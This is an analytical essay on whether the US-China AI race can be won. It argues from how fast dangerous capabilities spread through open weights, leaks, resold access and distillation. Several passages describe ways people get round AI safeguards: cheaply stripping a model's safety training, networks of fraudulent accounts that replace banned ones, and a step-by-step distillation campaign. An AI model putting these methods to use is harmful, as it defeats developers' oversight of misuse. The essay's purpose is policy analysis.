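# Can the US-China AI race be won? The argument from the spread of dangerous capabilities

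## The argument and the background it needs

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, and many officials in Washington say the two countries are in a race. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* opens by quoting US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has called China second and "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The Trump administration put the race in the title of its July 2025 AI action plan. The premise, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, is that the country that dominates AI will gain enormous economic, military and geopolitical benefits.

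One objection to this picture starts from the speed at which AI abilities spread. It concerns dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused them, chiefly in cyberattack and biological weapons. These appear first at the frontier, that is, in the most capable models in existence at a given time. The objection runs as follows:

1. Dangerous capabilities spread widely within months of appearing at the frontier.
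2. Nobody can undo the spread, and nobody can hold back the next capabilities.
3. So no state can keep a lead long enough to gain a lasting advantage.
4. Nor does being ahead protect a country from misuse by others.
5. So no outcome deserves the name of victory, and governments should handle the danger as a common one.

The claim about leads depends heavily on the claims about spread, because a country that could keep new capabilities to itself for several years might well turn them into a lasting advantage. The claim about protection is stronger, because a country can be far ahead and still be attacked by someone using last year's model, provided that model was good enough for the job. People who want the United States to stay in front can accept every fact about the spread and still reply that a few months may be enough to repair one's own software before attackers get the same tools, or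 to build the next model sooner. Much then depends on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in a follower's, and on what a government does with that time.

### Weights, and who publishes them

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts. Anyone who obtains the finished weights avoids that cost. They can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples to change how it behaves.

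The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface to a service the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request or ban the person who sent it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. Many people call such models "open source", although developers usually withhold the training data and code that outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch. The difference between open-weight and fully open-source models hardly matters for misuse because, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), the weights are the part a person needs to adapt a model to a new purpose.

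The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of two open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025. The larger is about 61 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end chip, while the smaller is about 13 gigabytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, is much bigger. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI published it in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), about 24 times as many as the larger OpenAI model. Stored equally compactly, it would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk, but a user would need some twenty of those high-end chips just to hold it in memory. Anyone can download the best open models, but running them takes more than a home computer, so a criminal group or a small company would have to buy or rent the hardware.

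Until recently, the open-weight models people talked about were almost always Meta's Llama models, as Lambert recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). Now the ones they talk about are mostly Chinese. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations releasing powerful open-weight models. In December 2025, Chinese labs had built 23 of the 25 top-scoring open models on a leaderboard where users compare and vote on models' answers. OpenAI and Mistral, a French company, had built one each.

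The pattern held through 2026. On its release, Kimi K3 ranked third on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, behind one closed model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, as Xinhua reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Chinese models still make up the majority of the most popular open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's own autumn survey. Outside China, Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1 and, according to The Rundown AI, pitched it as an American alternative to the Chinese models.

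Among American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI favor closed frontier models, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favor open ones, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). OpenAI has released open models, but they were weaker than its best closed ones. Companies publish weights for ordinary reasons. Free weights attract users and build a reputation among researchers, and the developer can still charge for running the model on its own servers. Users also benefit. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to a foreign company, and researchers in poorer countries can adapt models they could not have afforded to train.

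### Why nobody can recall a published model

When a developer publishes a model's weights on a hosting site, other people can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer then has no way to cut off their access or shut the model down. If the developer has second thoughts, the hosting site can delete its copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has saved or uploaded again. The developer also cannot correct a flaw for all users at once, as it could with a closed model, and can only offer a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

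When OpenAI published its own weights, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that it would have no way to add protections or withdraw access. Removing the refusals is also cheap. One team cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* stripped the safety training from a large Llama model for under $200 of computing time. Licenses do little to prevent misuse. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Özcan and colleagues take this as evidence that legal terms bind only those who choose to obey them.

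No one can list who holds the copies, either. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites a Chinese ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. One user may account for many downloads, so the figure doesn't show how many people have the models. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that no central source has complete information on where open models end up.

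The contrast with closed models is real but easy to overstate. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says that developers of closed models can "in theory" reduce, restrict or block access. The qualifier is needed because in practice developers have to notice misuse before they can respond to it.

All this shows that a published model stays published, but the second step of the argument also requires developers to keep publishing, which is a business decision they make anew with each model. Baidu, a Chinese technology giant whose chief executive had championed closed models, switched to publishing weights in June 2025, and a company can switch back just as quickly. A saved copy also has limited lasting value, because a model saved in 2026 will be no more capable in 2028 unless someone improves it, while the software it might attack could be better defended by then.

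Many specialists still expect the releases to continue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says leading open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed models and treats their wide spread as inevitable. It therefore recommends that societies prepare for the risks as well as try to make the models safer.

### Graylin and Triolo's article

Graylin and Triolo's *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* is the best-known early statement of the argument. MIT Technology Review published it on January 21, 2025. Alvin Wang Graylin was a vice president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC and had run its business in China. Paul Triolo advised companies on Chinese technology policy. The article was well timed, because DeepSeek, a startup from Hangzhou, had just released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before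 answering. Six days after the article appeared, alarm about R1 caused the chipmaker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day loss in market value in US stock market history.

Graylin and Triolo claimed that the gap in capability between the leading American and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared", and that Chinese developers were getting nearly the same results with a small fraction of the compute, the chips and running time that go into a model. This was too strong for January 2025. Their link for the claim about results, which survives in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, leads to a news report about a preview version of R1, which is weak evidence for a claim about two countries' industries. R1 did match OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody used it for economically valuable work. The paper also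 finds that two later Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success. The claim about the gap is therefore closer to true now, though a lag of some months remains.

Since October 2022, American export controls have kept the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers. Graylin and Triolo argued that this policy was backfiring because it had pushed China to build up its own industry faster. They quoted Gina Raimondo, the outgoing commerce secretary who had overseen the controls, calling the attempt to hold China back a "fool's errand". Supporters of the controls drew a different lesson from DeepSeek. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had access to unlimited compute, which implies that the controls were working to some extent.

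The article's most important claim for the argument is that the real threat comes from extremists and other rogue groups using advanced AI as a weapon. Graylin and Triolo wrote that China has to be careful about using AI against American interests, much as it has to be careful with nuclear weapons. They argued that rogue groups would hesitate far less, and that a determined attacker who has mastered the technology is very hard to stop. They wanted the US and Chinese governments to find and counter this threat together, with shared standards and a joint research effort modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

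The article does not explain how rogue groups would get frontier capabilities. Graylin and Triolo argued that two states had drawn level, but both states could still keep their best models from being released, and the article did not discuss open-weight models. Goldstein and Salib (2025) left a similar gap in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, which argued from R1's performance that the United States should collaborate with China. The claims about spread in the first two steps fill this gap. If capabilities reach the public within months, rogue groups get them too. According to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, small groups without expertise, or even individuals, may gain abilities that once belonged to large states and sophisticated militaries.

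Triolo returned to the subject in mid-2025 with *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in the Cairo Review. He wrote that no one can win such a race but that it already has many losers, including chip companies and their suppliers, whose losses he put at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was most worried by the belief that the first country to build AI with general human-level abilities will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. If both governments believe this, whether or not it is true, each has a motive to attack the other's data centers before the other builds such AI, and China has a motive to move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made.

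One of Triolo's remedies fits badly with the argument from spread. He wanted the whole industry to publish its weights eventually, so that neither government would have to guess how far along the other was. That makes sense if the greatest danger is a miscalculation between two states. But six months earlier he and Graylin had written that the greatest danger was misuse by terrorists and criminals, and publishing every frontier model would give those groups each new capability with no lag.

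### Two arguments that sound similar

People often combine the argument from spread with the claim that China is going to win. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models. R Street's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* blames American policy for driving away allies who might have built on American AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* sorts AI competition into four kinds of race. It argues that AI technology is too diffuse to contain, but also that China is competing in the kinds of race that offer more long-term value. Triolo himself credits China with "several advantages". All of these writers assume there is something to win, or at least a better position to hold.

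The argument from spread is easy to confuse with the argument that China will win, because both draw on the popularity of Chinese open-weight models. People who expect China to win see each download as a customer gained for the Chinese industry, whereas in the argument from spread it is another copy that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, the Chinese government gained no exclusive capability, and a criminal can download the same file to attack a Chinese bank or an American one. China could sell a great deal of AI and still have no protection against such attacks.

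The other neighboring argument is that whoever wins the race will lose control of the AI. The harm would come from the system itself, pursuing aims that its makers did not intend and cannot correct. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* comes close to this view in arguing that states may race on even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. The loss-of-control argument would hold even if one laboratory had the only powerful model in the world and no copy ever left it. The argument from spread requires only people with harmful aims and a model that does what they ask. Graylin and Triolo rejected the fear that more capable AI would become "increasingly evil" and rested their case on human attackers. One can accept either argument without the other, and their remedies differ. Securing the weights of a frontier model would slow its spread to criminals, but it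 would do little for a laboratory that cannot control what it has built.

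## What winning could mean, and who is racing

Whether anyone can win the AI race depends on what the winner would get, and people who call for winning it seldom say what that is. On September 13, 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help address the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Nine days later he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*), though the headline's phrase about dominating the world was not his. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean machines far more capable than people, but Trump may have meant AI in general, since he announced in the same speech that the US government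 would now use "super intelligence" as its term for it (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump at UN*).

Officials, executives and researchers who want to win the race have at least four different goals in mind. These goals differ in what would count as winning, how long a lead the winner needs, and how dispersal affects the winner's position. Dispersal is the spread of a capability to people whom neither its developer nor that developer's government controls.

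| The prize | What would count as the finish | Lead needed | Effect of dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive strategic advantage | One state can disarm its rivals or shut down their AI programs | Perhaps months, if AI greatly speeds up AI research; otherwise years | Prevents it, if rivals catch up before the leader acts |
| A lasting military or technical lead | None; the leader has to stay ahead in every generation | Longer than it takes to put a new capability into service, renewed each time | Erodes a lead in models; does much less to a lead in chips, factories or trained forces |
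| The largest share of users and of the economic gain | None; shares can shift every year | Little or none, if a cheaper model is good enough | Can help the country whose models spread |
| Safety from the other side's AI | Defenses that hold against whatever the rival can field | Long enough to prepare before the rival has the same capability | Leaves less time to prepare and adds other attackers |

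### A decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage large enough to allow "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the expectation that AI will provide such an advantage the "dominance doctrine" and reconstructs it from its advocates' writings. In this account, AI systems first take over most or all of the work of AI research. Progress then no longer depends on how fast people can work, and the developer with the best AI also has the best researchers, so its lead grows. The developer next uses that AI to build military capabilities, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or missile defenses that make nuclear deterrence useless. Finally, it halts all other AI programs,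 by threat or by force, which makes its position permanent. The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built. People who accept the rest of the doctrine but doubt this assumption expect humanity as a whole to lose.

Advocates think a small lead could be enough because AI could speed up research. Suppose a rival always stays three months behind. The gap in ability stays the same if research moves at a steady pace, but it doubles every three months if AI doubles the speed of research every three months.

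The best-known case for an American lead of this kind came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in June 2024. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people, was plausible by 2027. If it then improved itself quickly, he wrote, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against a country with nuclear weapons. He did not think an American victory was certain, and he expected China to be a formidable opponent if its government mobilized. But he argued that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for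 accepting limits on the spread of the technology.

The winner Aschenbrenner describes could stop capabilities from spreading, so their spread today does not answer him. For the argument from spread to work against him, they would have to spread fast enough to prevent anyone from winning.

Others made arguments similar to Aschenbrenner's. Amodei wrote in the same year that democracies might turn a temporary superiority in AI into a "durable advantage". In November 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many people concerned with AI policy in the Biden administration also came to believe that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly.

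One common reply is that the United States couldn't keep the atomic bomb to itself either. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, on this point. Wang thinks Chinese labs are behind, but not by years, and would probably follow an American superintelligence closely, so the American monopoly would not last unless the advantage were decisive immediately. Alvin Graylin, who argued in an earlier article with Paul Triolo that nobody could win the race, makes the same comparison for the Asia Society. He notes that the nuclear monopoly lasted just four years.

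Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang in a piece for the Lowy Institute, is less sure. He points out that the Second World War would have gone very differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second did a country much harm in the Cold War. So he thinks the answer depends on whether AI will be a more important weapon than the bomb, and whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

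The nuclear comparison seems weaker than the sceptics suggest, for two reasons. First, AI already does a good deal of the engineering behind new AI, whereas an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design a better one. Second, the United States never used its four-year nuclear monopoly to shut down the Soviet program by force, but under the dominance doctrine the winner of the AI race would do this to its rival or threaten to. Graylin partly concedes the second point when he writes that an American lead in superintelligence could vanish within weeks or months unless Washington were willing to use it, untested, in an all-out first strike. He expects devastating retaliation even if the strike succeeded.

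*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. It also cites others who think spies would soon pass any breakthrough to the other side.

In 2023, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those cycles have barely begun, so the prediction could still come true, but Kimi K3 ranked third on its release in July 2026, and no company looks too far ahead to catch yet. That evidence only covers the pace so far, however. If AI-driven research speeds up sharply, a rival with last quarter's model might be no better off than one with no model at all, and the spread of capabilities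 would not keep it in the race.

### Staying ahead and staying safe

A more modest aim is a lasting lead, in which one country fields better systems than its rival year after year without disarming anyone. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting most rapidly and effectively wins. Trump described a similar aim at the UN when he promised to keep the American lead over China. A race of this kind has no end, because a country that leads in 2026 has to lead again in 2027.

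Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, doubts that such a lead would be a single thing. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that the competition is splitting into several domains: the most advanced models, the chips and data centers that run them, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries use, and AI built into robots, factories and weapons. An edge in one does not automatically bring an edge in another. He thinks the likeliest result is an "asymmetric" division in which American companies sell the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies supply cheaper models to much of the world and put AI into machines. Kahl and Mitre had already counted five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including races to bring AI into national security organizations and into the economy.

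Kahl rejects the idea that one victory would settle everything, but he still thinks each domain is worth leading in. He wants the United States to prepare for a long competition while working with China on shared risks.

Dispersal also affects these domains unequally. Anyone can copy a published model, and engineers elsewhere can often learn a training method from a paper, but chip factories, power stations and an army's years of training with AI can't be copied this way. A state whose advantage lies mainly in those things could lose its lead in models and still field better forces. Dispersal is therefore much stronger evidence against a lasting lead in models than against a lasting military lead.

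Many people who want the United States to lead have a defensive aim. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies need enough strength to avoid "being undermined, conquered, or sabotaged by autocracies". OpenAI told the Trump administration in 2025 that American-led AI should prevail over authoritarian AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, a country wins if its rival can't use AI to coerce or attack it.

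Both countries could have this at once, unlike world domination. When an American company repairs a software flaw, it does not make anyone in China less safe. But measures that one side takes to protect itself can look threatening to the other. Transformer reports that Amodei proposed that a group of allies build AI quickly while denying their rivals advanced chips. Authoritarian states could then either liberalize in exchange for AI's economic benefits or face a superior military. He meant this to protect democracies, but a planner in Beijing could reasonably read it as a bid for a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

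### Winning the most users

The White House plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, begins with a race for "global dominance", which sounds like the dominance doctrine. Its next sentence describes something closer to market share. As Asia Times quotes it, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, called the plan a "roadmap to victory". Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, has been more specific than most about victory, saying it means that the world runs on American technology instead of China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction.

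Two people who both want to win can therefore want opposite policies. If the prize is reaching AGI first, keeping advanced chips out of China makes sense, which was roughly the Biden administration's reasoning. If the prize is users, every chip sold to a Chinese company helps by keeping that company dependent on American hardware. Sacks and Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued along these lines. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Kahl thinks this could help Chinese companies spread slightly less advanced but cheaper AI around the world, so a policy meant to protect America's position in one domain would weaken it in another.

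Graylin divides AI competition into four kinds of race. A simple race has a finish line and one winner, as when labs compete to be first to a given score on a test. He says the lead in such races changes hands almost every month and gives no lasting advantage. In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and tries to deny its rival the technology. An innovation race, such as in robotics or AI agents, has many rounds and can have many winners. A platform race never ends, and success in it depends on how many people adopt a company's models and build on them. Graylin believes the United States is putting most of its effort into the first two kinds and China into the last two.

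Some of his evidence for China's strength is about industry in general. For example, China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, but that is weak evidence of who makes the best use of AI. His figures on models are more relevant. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by spring 2026, and other developers had made more than 180,000 modified versions. In April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. The Chinese models released around Lunar New Year cost about a tenth as much to use as American models that were only a few percent better.

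In a platform race, the spread of a country's models can be an advantage. Developers who have built a product on a Chinese model have a reason to use the next version. Governments that want AI under their own control can run an open model on domestic machines, and Graylin says that Chinese models are becoming the usual choice for this in many developing countries. He expects Chinese companies to also offer these customers Chinese chips once the chips are good enough. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write that open models have earned China goodwill abroad. They also say the models pushed American companies, including OpenAI, to reconsider their position on publishing weights.

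This influence has limits. In 2026 the American company Cursor presented the coding model Composer 2 as its own work, but it turned out to be a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users who don't know that a product is partly Chinese can hardly think better of China because of it. A Chinese lab earns nothing when someone runs a downloaded copy of its model on their own machines, and Alibaba's managers are still arguing about whether to keep publishing models or protect revenue. American labs can also study whatever Chinese labs publish, so, as Graylin puts it, Chinese developers partly work as subsidiaries of American ones.

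China's position in the platform race also sets it back in the other races, because a published model gives the Chinese army no exclusive capability. This is a serious loss for a government that wants a decisive advantage, though one that mainly wants customers and influence may think the trade is worthwhile.

### Where the story of a race came from

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defense circles took notice at once. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also thought the talk partly reflected real changes in what companies and governments were doing.

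*When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how technology companies promoted the story. One of the co-authors, Yi-Ling Liu, presents much of its material for Transformer. In the earliest case involving an AI lab, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up, according to the New Yorker. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind China. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead.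 OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data.

Government also contributed to the race story. Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, recalls that policymakers in 2021 and 2022 first worried that anyone might misuse advanced AI, then narrowed their worry to China, which might misuse it or reach AGI first. The export controls of October 2022 followed. On this account, the race story displaced an older concern that was closer to the argument from spread.

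Liu shows convincingly that companies used the story and often gained by it. But people who benefit from a claim can still be right, and Liu grants that some of them sincerely believe it. The companies also wanted different things. Anthropic cited China as a reason to tighten limits on chip exports, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling more chips. There are interests on the other side too. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded two of the research organizations that she says helped shape the Biden administration's thinking.

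### Is China running the same race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is among American companies and that China isn't in it. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that the country's leaders have not made it a national goal. The government wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices, where it could raise productivity and help China move away from cheap exports. Liu adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has also not moved to pool the country's computing power, which a large national AGI project would require.

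But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the companies aiming at superintelligence and cite a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI by the state-owned Bank of China. Beijing funds computing capacity for AI companies and has pressed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Graylin stresses how independent these companies are but accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks important national interests are at stake.

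The lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project also doesn't prove that China isn't racing, because the United States doesn't have one either. A US congressional commission recommended one, but private companies are doing the work. If American companies pursuing AGI are enough to put the United States in a race, then Chinese companies with the same goal should be at least some evidence that China is in it too.

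Spending is better evidence of a difference. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Graylin puts American technology companies' commitments at over $800 billion a year. But it is hard to tell how much of this gap is China's choice and how much is forced on it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says Chinese labs have too few advanced chips and too little capital for an all-out bet on AGI to make sense. That suggests Chinese priorities might change if chips became plentiful. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say only that China does not "yet" appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they worry that an American sprint could provoke it to start.

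Some advocates of competition would still support it if China had no interest in AGI. NIPP (2026), an American think tank on defense policy, describes the technology race as a contest between two countries that want different world orders, with AI as a means of gaining the power to shape them. That kind of contest is real whatever either side thinks about superintelligence. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) disagrees, arguing that the competition with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing.

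The two countries seem to be competing seriously, but only partly for the same thing. Several American companies are trying to reach superintelligence first, and some of their supporters in government hope this will give the United States a lasting advantage. A few Chinese companies have the same ambition but much less money, and their government mostly wants AI to be useful and widely used.

The argument from spread doesn't depend on China racing. Graylin says that Chinese companies began publishing their models' weights for commercial reasons, without a national plan, and those reasons are enough for a company to put a capable model on the internet, whatever Beijing thinks about superintelligence.

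## How capabilities leave the leading laboratories

The laboratories that usually reach a new capability first, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep their best weights private. Most capabilities therefore spread in two stages. They pass from a leading laboratory to a follower with enough money and staff to build large models, and then, if the follower publishes its weights, to everyone else. A criminal can also bypass the follower by stealing a model or paying to use one.

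### Copies of the model, and access to it

When a developer publishes a model, as with Kimi K3, whoever downloads it gets the whole model and needs only the hardware and enough skill to run it. Even a very large download takes hours. The main delay comes earlier, while the developer catches up with the frontier and decides whether to publish.

Theft can spread just as much capability, and it can happen sooner. A thief could have a frontier model on the day its developer finishes training it, before any customer does. There is little public evidence of such theft. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Alvin Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, cites two incidents at Anthropic in spring 2026. Unauthorized people reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that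 the company had restricted because of its hacking ability, and the company accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither incident is known to have given anyone model weights. But a spy agency that stole weights would be unlikely to announce it, so thefts may have happened without becoming public.

Buying access takes only money and involves no lag. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude, its family of models, in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so resellers open accounts under false pretenses and sell the access on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. It mixed different customers' traffic to make each harder to spot, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The buyer never holds the weights, so the access ends when Anthropic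 finds the account, but hostile users can use the model until then. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the operations Anthropic disrupted included those of a hacking group whose methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, which is based in Russia.

### Papers, people and rediscovery

A research paper gives readers only a method. They still need chips, training data, engineers and months for a training run. Graylin notes that Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with each major model, so methods pass easily from China to the United States.

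The leading American companies publish much less about their methods, so people who change jobs matter more in carrying knowledge from them to Chinese companies. An engineer can bring knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which expensive experiments failed. Tencent, for example, recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in 2025 and made him its chief AI scientist. It is hard to say how much time such a hire saves, because the new employer has no reason to disclose it.

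In independent rediscovery, a company develops a capability that another already has, with no help except perhaps the news that it is possible. It has to supply all the research and compute itself, so only a handful of companies can take this route, but they are working on much the same problems and can succeed at about the same time. Graylin notes that soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos, benchmarks showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performing as well in cybersecurity, and anyone could use GPT-5.5. Restricting Mythos therefore did not keep the capability from the public. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5.5's weights, so it could still watch for misuse.

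### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It gives the follower more than a paper would and less than the weights would. A typical campaign goes roughly like this:

1. The follower chooses the skills it wants, such as coding, and prepares many thousands of prompts that exercise them.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
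3. It throws out bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student on what is left, adjusting the weights so that the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answer. If *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the student gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, training reduces the sum of −log *p*(*y*|*x*) over all the saved pairs.
5. It may go on to reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. The teacher can write the tasks or mark the attempts.

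Anthropic says it caught DeepSeek doing several of these things. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria.

The follower still needs a reasonably capable model to start from, chips to train it on and people who know how. It saves much of the cost of finding good answers, since the teacher's developer has already paid for that. Companies routinely do the same thing with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. A follower can also start quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese developer, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

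Amodei wrote in July 2026, in a statement for Anthropic, that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them match or surpass it. He has an interest in the matter, but there are good reasons to expect this limit. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers, so a perfect student would also copy the teacher's mistakes, and it would have no solution to copy where the teacher can't solve a problem. The follower also has to wait until it can query the teacher, and by then the teacher's developer is usually working on the next model.

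This limit applies only to imitation. In the fifth step, the student learns from the results of its own attempts, so it could in principle overtake its teacher. A follower can also combine several teachers with different strengths. The final gains would then come from the follower's own research and compute. No distilled model is known to have passed the frontier this way.

The teacher's refusal to demonstrate dangerous skills probably helps stop narrow ones, such as making a pathogen, from spreading. It helps much less with hacking, which draws on the same programming skill that followers most want to copy. Anthropic adds that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards against harmful use.

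### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had also targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

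By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations the company had disrupted since the previous December, and according to CyberScoop it named seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total for all three companies. It also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had switched to quietly forwarding their own customers' conversations to Claude and training on its replies, so some people who thought they were talking to a Chinese model were getting answers from an American one.

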